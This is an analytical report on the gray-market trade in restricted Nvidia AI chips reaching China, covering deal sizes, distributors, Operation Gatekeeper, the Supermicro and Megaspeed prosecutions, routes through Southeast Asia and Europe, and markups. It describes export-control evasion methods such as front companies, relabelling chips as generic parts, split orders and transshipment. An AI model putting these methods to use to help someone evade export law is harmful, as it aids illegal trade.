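Swanson and Fu reported another deal of this size eight days before The Information's article. A business owner in the Shenzhen market told them that the market "cannot be restricted" and that he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. As proof, he showed them photographs and a message in which he and his supplier arranged an April 2024 delivery for $103 million. According to GZERO Media's summary of the Times article, the shipment went to a nearby warehouse.

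The message is better evidence than the photographs because it connects the claim to a month, a price and a second party. But a seller chooses which messages to show, and a message arranging a delivery does not prove that the servers arrived.

It is also unclear which sale the $103 million refers to. Epoch AI treats it as the resale value and puts the maker's price at about $50 million. But the message was between the seller and his supplier, so the sum may well be what the seller paid. In that case, someone further up the supply chain had already taken a large profit, and the final customer paid more than $103 million.

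This man was a distributor if he bought the servers and resold them, or a broker if he only connected his supplier with a customer. Either way, he was not running an ordinary market stall, because more than 2,000 chips fill at least 250 eight-chip servers, which together weigh over 25 tonnes.

Swanson and Fu wrote that the sales described to them would be far larger than any previously reported in China. They found no evidence that the banned chips in the markets had come directly from Nvidia. The company told them it "cannot track products after they are sold" but would act against any customer it found breaking the rules.

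The largest single deal reported in 2024 involved a broker known as Mike. Epoch AI lists it as 4,800 chips with the computing capacity of H100s, worth $180 million at the maker's price and $230 million on resale. CNAS also includes a 4,800-chip transaction among its largest cases, but both organisations rely on press reports, so this is not independent confirmation.

The $50 million gap between Mike's two prices is the combined gross margin of everyone between the server maker and the buyer, and Epoch AI does not break it down. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three deals reported by the Times and The Information. They probably kept less than that, because they also had to pay for transport, warehouses and other middlemen. By comparison, BIS had $55 million to spend on all its export enforcement in 2024.

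### The Financial Times and a billion dollars in sales

The 2024 reports describe individual deals. The best evidence on distributors is a Financial Times investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025), which added up sales by several companies. Wu and Olcott examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoke to several people with direct knowledge of the deals. They estimated that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025.

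The distributors came from Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen, and from Zhejiang and Anhui in eastern China. They sold H100s and H200s, but the B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available chip. In May, several distributors began selling B200s to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI groups.

Most B200s came in what the Financial Times calls a rack, a complete eight-chip server that a data centre could plug in and run immediately. With its packaging, each rack was about the size of a large suitcase.

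Some sellers let customers test the servers, and buyers tended to check the goods and take them away on the spot. Social media groups matched hundreds of traders with data-centre suppliers. One distributor said there was "no shortage" and compared the trade to "a seafood market".

William's customer had to order from abroad through a front company and wait, but a data-centre supplier buying from one of these distributors in 2025 could inspect a server already in China. The distributor, or someone further up the chain, had brought it across the border and taken the risk of losing the shipment.

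Some distributors offered even larger systems. One claimed to have sold ten racks built around the GB200, Nvidia's top product at the time, for almost 40 million yuan ($5.6 million) each. Each rack is a full-size cabinet that normally holds 72 chips, so ten would hold about 720. The Financial Times could not verify the sale, but several distributors advertised the racks at similar prices and said customers could collect them in China. Others advertised future stock of the B300, which Nvidia had not yet begun to mass-produce.

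The billion-dollar figure is better supported than any seller's boast, but it is still an estimate. It could be too high, because some contracted sales fall through. Servers were also resold, so the same one could appear in two contracts, and the article does not explain how the reporters avoided counting it twice. The figure could also be too low, because the reporters could count only the sales they knew about.

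American prosecutors later alleged, in a case against Supermicro employees, that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, which is consistent with the Financial Times's billion-dollar total. Epoch AI warns against adding the two sums together because some of the same servers may be in both. It estimates that the billion dollars represents about 24,000 chips, assuming that 55% were B200s.

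Nvidia had long said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It gave the Financial Times much the same argument against using smuggled chips as it gave Reuters about the repair trade. Wu and Olcott found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew about them.

Multiplying the figure by four would not give a reliable estimate of a year's sales, because buyers had just lost the H20 and some rushed to order before the United States tightened its rules for Southeast Asia. Several distributors said sales dropped noticeably once Washington promised to allow the H20 again. China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI considers it unclear whether the gray market recovered. Even before the H20 ban, some sellers claimed they could deliver dozens of servers at once and up to hundreds within a month, according to early 2025 reporting that Arpu summarises.

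### Gate of the Era

One of the largest sellers of B200s was an Anhui company whose name translates as "Gate of the Era". Wu and Olcott report that it and its affiliates sold nearly $400 million of such products, about two-fifths of the billion-dollar total. From mid-May it obtained at least two shipments of a few hundred servers each, which it sold to data-centre suppliers and other companies, sometimes through secondary distributors.

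The number of chips follows from the price.

1. In July 2025 a server with eight B200s cost between 3 million and 3.5 million yuan. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* gives the lower price as about $420,000, and the Financial Times gives the upper one as $489,000.
2. Dividing $400 million by $489,000 gives about 820 servers. Dividing it by $420,000 gives about 950.
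3. At eight chips per server, that is roughly 6,500 to 7,600 chips.

Two shipments of 410 to 475 servers each would account for the whole amount, which fits the phrase "a few hundred". The real number may be somewhat lower, because the company started selling when prices were higher. In mid-May a server cost more than 4 million yuan, or about $560,000. At that price, $400 million would have bought only about 715 servers, or 5,700 chips. The calculation also assumes that all the sales were of B200s and that sales between affiliates did not inflate the total.

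6,500 to 7,600 B200s have roughly the computing capacity of 16,000 to 19,000 H100s. That is about seven or eight times William's order, though Gate of the Era sold to several customers.

Between mid-May and July, each server lost at least 500,000 yuan in market value. A distributor with 300 unsold servers would have lost at least 150 million yuan, or about $21 million, while a broker without stock would have lost nothing on the servers. The risk of holding stock may be one reason distributors wanted to sell on the spot.

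Gate of the Era was only a few months old, founded in February 2025 amid growing speculation that the United States would stop H20 sales. Its sole owner is a Shanghai group with the same name, registered on the same day. The filings also list China Century, another Shanghai company, as the largest shareholder, presumably through that group.

The Financial Times visited Gate of the Era's registered headquarters, in a government-run industrial park for cryptography companies, and found that the company had not yet moved in. At its previous registered address, reporters found a property investment group that had been there for more than two years and said it had no connection with the company. Gate of the Era declined to comment by telephone.

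China Century said it had not bought Nvidia's chips, had no related business and did "smart city work". Its website mentioned a laboratory in Silicon Valley and a supply-chain centre in Singapore, and named the cloud businesses of Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu as partners. The name of ByteDance's cloud business disappeared from the site after the Financial Times asked about it. ByteDance's cloud business said companies routinely manage unauthorised use of their logos.

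None of this proves that Gate of the Era smuggled anything. It could have bought servers that others had already brought into China, and selling them there is generally legal. The evidence that it sold servers comes from documents seen by the Financial Times and people who knew of the deals. The empty offices mainly show how little one can learn from public records about who ran or supplied the company.

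Product specifications and photographs of packaging suggested that many of the B200 servers sold by Gate of the Era and other distributors originally came from Supermicro. The Financial Times did not suggest that Supermicro knew about the sales, and the company said it complied with all US export rules.

### Sharetronic's invoices

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes invoice records from China's tax administration about Sharetronic Data Technology, a Shenzhen company that sells and rents AI servers. In May and June 2025, Sharetronic sold 276 Supermicro servers and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for about $92 million. With eight chips each, the 308 servers would hold 2,464 chips.

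Sharetronic had offered AI servers as collateral for bank loans and given a credit agency redacted copies of its invoices. Most of the invoices described the servers only in general terms, but Bloomberg saw two that named the models. A company applying for a loan has a reason to overstate its assets, but inventing sales in the tax records would be risky. The invoices are also more convincing than a seller's offer to a reporter.

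The invoices do not identify the chips. Supermicro's product page lists the H100 and H200 for its model, while Dell's lists those two as well as the H20 and chips from AMD and Intel. All of these chips required a licence by the dates on the invoices, but their legality depends on when they entered China. The H20 needed no licence until April 2025, so the Dell servers were legal if they contained H20s imported before then. The Supermicro servers are unlikely to be old stock from before the ban, because the United States restricted the H100 before Supermicro first shipped that server model.

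The records also don't show where Sharetronic got the servers or who used them. Because the buyer was its own subsidiary, the $92 million is an internal price, and the sale may have been little more than a transfer within the company. The invoices date from the same months as the contracts the Financial Times cited, so the newspaper's billion-dollar figure may already include some of these servers.

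Sharetronic said that all its assets had come through "legal and compliant channels" and that its servers provided computing services to clients. It said it had no business relationship with Supermicro and, citing confidentiality, would not name its suppliers or customers. Dell said it had no record of the alleged sales. Both denials could be true if the servers had passed through several resellers.

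Sharetronic is also linked to Nvidia through Guangzhou Fcloud Technology, a joint venture it founded in 2024. Fcloud soon became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status for companies that run AI data centres. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that Fcloud would need approval from both governments before it acquired any H200 servers. That response does not explain how Sharetronic acquired the servers on its invoices. Tom's Hardware acknowledges that the records do not prove Sharetronic broke US export rules.

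### Order sizes

Orders of a few hundred chips, like those one Shenzhen vendor described to Swanson and Fu, fall between the suitcase trade and these bulk deals. In November 2025, US authorities made arrests in Florida, Alabama and California in a smuggling case (Fortune, 2025). According to Epoch AI, 400 A100s were allegedly diverted in that case.

Many shipments are much smaller. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H200s. Some may have been parts of larger orders, since Hsu's agreement with Lenovo shows that sellers split orders.

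A few large deals can outweigh many small ones. CNAS calculated from press reports that an average vendor sold about 200 restricted chips a year, so the appliance company's order equalled the annual sales of 12 such vendors. Bulk deals look more common than they are because reporters are more likely to hear and write about large orders, although the largest sellers also have the most reason to avoid reporters.

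The table lists reported orders and sales by number of chips. The last row is a total for several sales, and some other rows are allegations or sellers' claims.

| Chips | Order or sale | Reported value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Student courier from Singapore, 2023 | Not reported | Interviews by The Wall Street Journal |
| 60 | Two shipments to a Shenzhen merchant, March 2024 | Not reported | Customs filings, which did not name the model |
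| 200–300 | Typical company order to one Shenzhen vendor, 2024 | Not reported | The vendor's statement to Swanson and Fu |
| 400 | A100s in the Florida case | Not reported | Allegations by US prosecutors |
| More than 2,000 | Servers sent from Hong Kong to the mainland, April 2024 | $103 million | Photographs and a supplier's message |
| 2,400 | H100s for the appliance company, 2024 | $120 million | Interviews and documents reviewed by The Information |
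| 2,400 | Hsu's order from Lenovo, 2025; first shipment detained | $55.6 million | Court documents |
| About 2,460 | Sharetronic's sale to its subsidiary, May–June 2025 | $92 million | Tax invoices, which did not name the chips |
| 4,800 | "Mike" | $230 million | Press reports, as listed by Epoch AI |
| About 6,500–7,600 | Gate of the Era and affiliates, mid-May to July 2025 | Nearly $400 million | Documents and sources of Wu and Olcott; chip count calculated from the price |

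## How the chips reach mainland China

Most of the restricted chips on sale in Shenzhen were first sold lawfully. **Diversion** is the step at which they leave the lawful supply chain for a destination that US rules forbid. It can happen in an American warehouse before export, or in Malaysia after a lawful export. Where it happens determines which seller and which government had a chance to notice it.

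### The lawful chain

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. It sells most of its data-centre chips to server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo. Large cloud companies usually buy servers directly from these makers. Smaller customers go through a distributor, which orders in bulk, or a reseller, which buys from the distributor and may add installation and support. A chip can therefore have three or four owners before anyone uses it.

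Each seller deals mainly with the next buyer. Lenovo knows who ordered a baseboard, but a buyer who resells it has little reason to tell Lenovo, let alone Nvidia. Resellers also prefer to keep their customers' names secret so that suppliers can't sell to those customers directly. Governments also lose track of the hardware. An exporter has to declare the foreign recipient when a server leaves the United States, but a later shipment from Singapore to Hong Kong creates no American customs record.

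Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). That fits some of the known cases. In others the alleged diverter was a step closer to Nvidia, and the accused in the largest prosecution so far include a co-founder of Supermicro, which buys directly from Nvidia.

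Sellers check their customers more carefully when the order is large or when they have more to lose. Nvidia staff inspected the Malaysian company that fronted for the eastern China order of 300 servers, but nobody is likely to visit a buyer of ten cards. An authorised distributor that breaks the rules can lose its supply of Nvidia products, whereas a small reseller abroad may have bought its stock from another reseller and so have no agreement with Nvidia to lose. The small reseller probably employs nobody to study US export law, and US prosecutors will seldom pursue it. It also earns the same margin whoever the customer is.

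A **front company** exploits these gaps by posing as the real customer, so that the last sale anyone checks looks normal. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* compares five American prosecutions and describes companies that appeared legitimate and goods that passed through Southeast Asia.

In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Harithas divides the route into four stages: the first purchase, evasion of customs controls, departure from port, and transshipment (sending goods through one or more third countries on the way to their final destination). Harithas identifies 11 possible tactics and argues that evasion is probably more common than officials suspect, partly because smugglers can combine several.

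Harithas proposes that the US government certify chip distributors and require the use of approved freight companies, which would report any shipment that didn't arrive on time. Certification might well have stopped a little-known Texas company from buying hundreds of H100s. It would do less to prevent diversion that begins after a lawful export, and very little to prevent diversion arranged by someone inside a server maker.

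### Sixty baseboards from North Carolina

That Texas company was Hao Global, whose owner, Alan Hao Hsu, later placed the 300-baseboard order with Lenovo. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million, one of the few purchases that can be traced all the way to Shenzhen. Each board holds eight chips, so the company paid $22,500 each for 480 H100s, close to the price per chip in the later order.

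The boards reportedly went from North Carolina, where Lenovo has its American headquarters, through New York, Singapore and Hong Kong. US law treats the stages of such a journey differently:

1. Between North Carolina and New York, the boards stayed inside the United States. Lenovo had sold them to an American company, and a domestic sale needs no export licence.
2. The shipment from New York to Singapore was an export. In 2024 a genuine Singaporean customer could generally have received H100s without a licence, unless it had a Chinese parent. But when goods are only passing through a country, US rules treat the shipment as an export to the place where they are going. The boards therefore needed a licence for China before they left New York.
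3. Hong Kong would have required a licence even as a final destination, just as the mainland would.
4. From Hong Kong the boards went on to Shenzhen. This last crossing brought them into the mainland, which makes the case one of smuggling and not only of illegal export.

The diversion therefore took place in the United States, before the boards crossed the first of three borders. Singapore's customs officers had no obvious reason to stop them. Transshipment is a large and mostly lawful business in both Singapore and Hong Kong.

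Lenovo had a better chance to catch the diversion than anyone later in the supply chain, but its customer lied. In the 300-baseboard order, Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user. If that had been true, the sale would probably have been legal, since most Thai companies could receive H100s without a licence in early 2025. A seller who checked only whether the stated destination was allowed would have found nothing wrong.

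### Operation Gatekeeper

Hao Global's shipments became public through Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation of several linked smuggling schemes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reported in December 2025 that Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients.

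The $160 million includes attempted exports, so it is not the value of what reached China. Agents detained the first part of the 300-baseboard order in Atlanta, and the Justice Department lists Hong Kong and "other destinations" alongside China for the goods that left the United States. The 1,776 H100s that Epoch AI counts as having reached China would have cost about $40 million at the price Hsu paid in October 2024, a quarter of the $160 million. Some of the difference may come from H200s, or from prosecutors valuing the chips at more than Lenovo charged.

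Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Separately, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash across the whole investigation, so some of it may not have come from Hsu.

The wire transfers came to nearly five times the cost of the October order. Hsu was evidently buying with his customers' money, as he did for the larger order the following January.

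Prosecutors charged two other men. One is Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese citizen living in Brooklyn who owns a New York technology company. The complaint against him alleges that his associates obtained GPUs through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers in several American warehouses then allegedly relabelled the chips as generic computer parts for export.

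Benlin Yuan, a Canadian citizen, ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics company, and later discussed what to tell the authorities after they detained some equipment. The Justice Department alleges that Gong and Yuan each conspired with employees of that logistics company and of an AI company in China. If so, the logistics company had its own people checking the GPUs in the United States as well as transporting goods, much as mainland distributors' customers checked servers before taking them away.

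Hsu, whose guilt is established, faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing scheduled for 18 February 2026. Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. The complaints against Gong and Yuan were allegations. Gong faced up to ten years in prison and Yuan up to twenty, and both were in custody when the department announced the case.

The announcement drew little attention. As The Wire China notes, President Trump said the same day that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, one of the two models Hsu had been exporting.

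A later case suggests that Hao Global was not an isolated example. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment over servers that Lui allegedly sent to China through third countries with false paperwork. An FBI official alleged that he had sold the equipment to the Chinese government. If proven, the case would be nearly twice the size of Hsu's. Like Hsu, Lui owned a small American company, which could buy hardware in the United States and deal with export later.

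### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men in a much larger case. They allege that the men arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to customers in China. The indictment dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). BIS tightened its chip rules that month.

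Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of the servers reached China in April and May 2025. The total could be considerably higher, since that figure is a minimum and covers only two months. News reports often value the diverted servers at $2.5 billion, but that is how much the Southeast Asian company bought, and some of those servers may have stayed where they were supposed to be.

The indictment does not name the company. Press reports later identified it as OBON, of Bangkok, and named Alibaba as an alleged recipient of some of the servers. Only individuals are charged in the case, not OBON, Supermicro or Nvidia.

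A superseding indictment, which replaces the original, added a fourth man in December. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names only three people because Ting-Wei Sun had already pleaded guilty.

| Defendant | Position and alleged role | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder of Supermicro; arranged sales | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
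| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Supermicro employee; worked with Liaw | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker and contractor | Pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Head of a Chinese electronics company; financed purchases and coordinated shipments | Newly charged; believed to be in China |

Patel (2026) reports in the business-blog article *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence.

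Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the government. He also admitted obstructing justice. His plea makes it much harder to argue that no scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or prove that the smuggling totaled $2.5 billion.

The allegations also suggest that sellers don't always simply lose track of their goods. AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that members of Supermicro's compliance team raised concerns about suspicious purchases, and that Liaw allegedly pressed them to "speed up their compliance review". On this account, people inside the company had the information, but a senior person with an interest in the sales kept the company from acting on it. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived inspectors about servers that had already gone to China.

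Supermicro says it is cooperating with the investigation and that the alleged conduct violated its policies and controls. The prosecutors' account is partly consistent with that defence, since they allege that the defendants misled the company about where the servers were going. But a compliance department offers limited protection if a co-founder can rush it, whatever its written rules.

### Megaspeed

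The December indictment connects the Supermicro case to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed's large purchases had already attracted suspicion. C4ADS, citing Bloomberg and the New York Times, describes the company as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025.

Published estimates put those imports at no fewer than 136,000 GPUs, of which about 86,000 had a known location. That count is consistent with the $4.6 billion total, which works out to about $34,000 per GPU, a plausible price for chips that mostly came in servers. At that average, the 50,000 GPUs without a known location would have cost about $1.7 billion.

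Megaspeed's unlocated chips were not necessarily smuggled. They could be in a warehouse waiting for a data centre to open, or in a building that nobody outside the company has identified. Megaspeed could also have sold some of them lawfully within Southeast Asia. Serving Chinese customers doesn't prove smuggling either, since those customers could rent the chips over a network without importing them.

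Megaspeed's ownership raises a separate legal question, because C4ADS found a complicated set of owners who may have ties to China. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* summarises a Financial Times report that attributes $4.6 billion of imports to a Malaysian subsidiary, evidently the same trade. The report links the supply chain to Hu Xiaowei, whom US authorities associate with Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. If Megaspeed turned out to have a Chinese parent, the 2023 ownership rule would apply, and exporting even the 86,000 located GPUs might have been unlawful, though they would not be smuggled goods.

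According to AP, prosecutors allege in the indictment that Megaspeed presents itself as a lawful cloud business while helping to divert Nvidia hardware to China. Oreskovic writes that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked the company to smuggling.

The alleged arrangement put more companies between Supermicro and the customer. In the spring of 2025, Liaw allegedly told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that some contained Blackwell chips. If each server held eight GPUs, the purchase would have included more than 8,000. Shao allegedly worked for Megaspeed while running his own company, financed server purchases, and coordinated their shipment to China. According to the allegations in AFP's *US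 indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), he used firms he owned to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China.

Japan had rarely appeared in earlier accounts of the trade. It is a close American ally, and its companies can generally buy advanced chips without a licence, so an order from a Japanese company would draw less scrutiny than one from Megaspeed. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, which would have given the company a reason to keep its name off the paperwork.

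Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025. In July, according to the indictment, Liaw told Shao that Supermicro was starting to take orders for newly allocated servers and asked him to "quickly order 256", which would hold about 2,000 GPUs. It is unclear from AP's account whom those servers were for or whether Shao ordered them. But Nvidia's list could work only if sellers knew the real buyer for each order, and prosecutors allege that Shao's companies existed partly to hide the real buyers.

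Megaspeed has said it operates a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal investigation. The company itself faces no charges in this case. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. By then he had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, though the company had earlier said it had no evidence of any diversion. After the indictment, Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

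Adding the sums in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases could count some servers twice, because Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports may include servers that also appear in the Supermicro prosecution. Both figures measure purchases, and an unknown part of what was bought went on to China.

### Shipments in the trade records

Criminal cases mostly involve large schemes. Trade records show smaller shipments, but only when the paperwork identifies the chips. C4ADS found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Their combined value was about $13.4 million, slightly more than Hsu's first purchase from Lenovo and less than 3% of what prosecutors say moved through the Supermicro scheme in two months.

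The method explains much of the difference, because C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents explicitly mention. A shipment of H100s described as generic computer parts, such as those in the complaint against Gong, would not appear. The 50 shipments it counted were either poorly disguised or not disguised at all. An exporter in India who forwards Nvidia GPUs to Hong Kong may have no reason to hide them from Indian customs, which enforces Indian law.

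C4ADS therefore concludes that its total almost certainly understates the trade. That seems right, but the records do not show by how much. There is also some doubt about individual shipments, because the records do not usually show whether the exporter had an American licence, and goods that stopped in Hong Kong may have gone somewhere other than the mainland. US policy did, however, make a licence unlikely for most of this period.

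The licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2026 for places with a high risk of diversion covers Malaysia but not Vietnam or India. Exports of advanced chips to Vietnam had generally needed a licence since 2023, but India remained comparatively open. If traders were already routing chips through India before the new rule, the restriction on Malaysia gives them a reason to do so more.

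Taiwan differs from the other starting points because its factories make most of the chips and many of the servers. Taiwanese prosecutors brought their own cases over AI hardware in 2026, but press accounts disagree about whom they charged, and without a court document, little can be learned about the route from these cases. Customs filings are firmer evidence that such goods leave Taiwan for the mainland. They record 40 Nvidia GPUs that a Shenzhen merchant received from a Taiwanese exporter in March 2024, but don't identify the models.

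### Buying in Europe

By December 2026 smugglers were also buying chips in the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Denmark, according to the Financial Times investigation that TechSpot summarises. People in the trade told the newspaper that sellers began redirecting shipments through Europe in late 2025 and had done so more often in recent months. The chips go from Europe to Hong Kong and then to the mainland.

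Smugglers buy chips in Europe partly because the first sale looks domestic. Hindustan Times' *Smugglers reroute Nvidia chips to China through Europe amid US crackdown* (2026) reports that European distributors face fewer checks when they sell to local customers than sellers dealing with buyers in parts of Asia. A sale to a company in Germany doesn't raise the questions that a sale to a new company in Malaysia would, and the distributor may never learn that the chips have left. Hsu's purchases in the United States had the same advantage.

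Morales (2026), in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia*, attributes the disruption of the Asian route to the new American licence requirement. The requirement can explain only the latest increase in European purchases, because those purchases began about a year before it took effect. Earlier pressure probably started the move to Europe. Malaysia had introduced its own permit for American AI chips in July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

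Smuggling routes through Europe have not replaced the supply lost from Southeast Asia, because they mostly carry single chips rather than complete servers. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange results constantly, and separate cards in an ordinary server usually have slower connections than chips mounted together on a baseboard. Without suitable baseboards, a few hundred loose chips may be less useful for training than the same number in finished servers, though they can still run existing models well.

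People in the trade told the Financial Times that the European routes have less capacity and are less reliable than the old ones, and that the resulting shortage has helped push up prices in China. Their account fits the shift from servers to individual cards, though sellers have some interest in exaggerating a shortage. A scheme like the one alleged at Supermicro could move hundreds of servers through a single customer, while a distributor selling cards to European businesses has far fewer to offer and would notice an order for thousands.

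The evidence for this route is still limited compared with the American cases. It comes mainly from interviews with unnamed people in the trade, and the published accounts give no total for the chips involved. The British and French authorities declined to comment to the newspaper. Germany's customs directorate said it was monitoring developments in cross-border trade, and the Danish authorities said they closely monitored compliance.

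European governments may have more reason to act than Singapore did. Sending the chips on to China without a licence violates US rules wherever the seller bought them. Ticinonews' *Chip Nvidia, il contrabbando verso la Cina passerebbe dall'Europa* (2026) reports that, according to experts quoted by the Financial Times, it might also break European laws, including those on customs fraud. One person in the trade did not expect legal risk to discourage the buyers, saying that "as long as there is money, they will do just about anything."

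## Prices and delivery times

A **markup** is the difference between the gray-market price and the ordinary price outside China, as a percentage of the ordinary price. A chip that costs $10,000 abroad and $15,000 in Shenzhen has a markup of 50%. Both prices are usually estimates. Vendors quote asking prices, which a buyer may bargain down, and the price outside China depends on the seller and the size of the order.

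### Single chips in 2024

The 25 sellers that The Wall Street Journal reached in July 2024 typically asked $22,500 for an A100, 125% more than the usual price of about $10,000. For the newer H100, they asked $32,400, 30% more than the usual price of about $25,000. Lenovo charged Hao Global $22,500 per H100 that October, so the newspaper's figure for the usual H100 price was about right or slightly high.

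The A100's markup was also larger in dollars, at $12,500 compared with $7,400 for the H100. An A100 has about a third of an H100's computing power, so a buyer paid nearly $70,000 for enough A100s to match one $32,400 H100. The Journal does not explain this, so what follows is inference.

Compatibility is a better explanation for the high markup on A100s than handling costs. Chinese companies and universities bought A100s lawfully until August 2022, and someone with a broken card in a server full of A100s needs another A100. A fixed handling cost would be a larger percentage of a cheaper chip's price, but it would add the same number of dollars to both chips, and the student courier earned only $100 a chip. New A100s were probably also getting scarce, because server makers had moved on to the H100 and had fewer A100s left over to sell. If so, the ordinary price in 2024 was above $10,000, and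 the real markup was smaller.

Rents from the same year suggest that few large buyers paid $22,500 a chip. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, which summarises a Financial Times report, puts the rent for a server with eight A100s at $6 an hour in China and about $10 in the United States. A server rented out constantly at $6 an hour would earn about $53,000 a year. Eight A100s at the sellers' price cost $180,000, so the owner would need more than three years to recover the cost of the chips, even before paying for electricity. The data centres that charged $6 had presumably paid much less for their chips and bought many of them before the ban.

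### Bulk orders

The three largest deals reported in 2024 cost about 50% to 60% more per chip than a single H100 from the sellers in the Journal's reporting, although buyers normally expect a discount for quantity.

| Deal | Total price | Chips | Price per chip | Markup over $37,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The appliance company's order through William | $120 million | 2,400 | $50,000 | 33% |
| Shipment from Hong Kong, April 2024 | $103 million | About 2,000 | $51,500 | 37% |
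| "Mike" | $230 million | 4,800 | $47,900 | 28% |

The main reason is that the appliance company's order, as The Information reported it, and the Hong Kong shipment both consisted of complete servers, not loose chips. Epoch AI lists the maker's price in Mike's deal as $180 million, or $37,500 a chip and $300,000 a server.

Relative to that price, the markups in the table are all close to the 30% markup on a loose H100. So the server accounts for most of the difference between $32,400 and $50,000, and bulk buyers do not seem to have paid an unusually large premium for risk. However, the $37,500 figure comes from a single deal, and the close match may be partly coincidence.

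Epoch AI estimates the maker's price for the Hong Kong shipment at $50 million, which implies a much larger markup of 106%. That is $25,000 a chip, the price of a loose H100, so the markup compares the price of finished servers with that of bare chips. The markup also depends on $103 million being the final resale price, which is uncertain.

A 30% markup has to cover transport, front companies, lost shipments and everyone's profit. If a smuggler pays for every server in advance and charges 30% above cost for those that arrive, losing 23% of them eliminates the profit, even with no other expenses. Few people would accept that markup if they expected to lose one shipment in four.

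### A broker's margin

A seller's **gross margin** is the sale price minus the purchase price, as a percentage of the sale price. **Markup** is the same difference as a percentage of the purchase price. In Mike's deal, the purchase price was $180 million and the sale price was $230 million, so the $50 million difference was a gross margin of 22% and a markup of 28%.

When a server passes through several middlemen, the total markup can be much higher than any one middleman's margin, so the buyer's price is a poor guide to what each broker earned. For example, if a server maker charges $300,000, a smuggler sells the server to a distributor for $360,000, and the distributor sells it to a data centre for $400,000, the total markup is 33%, but the distributor's gross margin is only 10%.

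### Prices from 2023 to 2026

The table converts 2026 yuan prices at 6.83 to the dollar, the rate Reuters used that April. The B200 rows use an ordinary price of about $326,000, calculated from the Financial Times's statement that $489,000 was about 50% above American prices. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* relays both of the newspaper's figures.

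| Date | Goods | Gray-market price | Ordinary price | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One A100 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 100% |
| July 2024 | One A100 | $22,500 | $10,000 | 125% |
| July 2024 | One H100 | $32,400 | $25,000 | 30% |
| Mid-May 2025 | Server with eight B200s | Over $560,000 | $326,000 | Over 70% |
| July 2025 | Server with eight B200s | $420,000–$489,000 | $326,000 | 30–50% |
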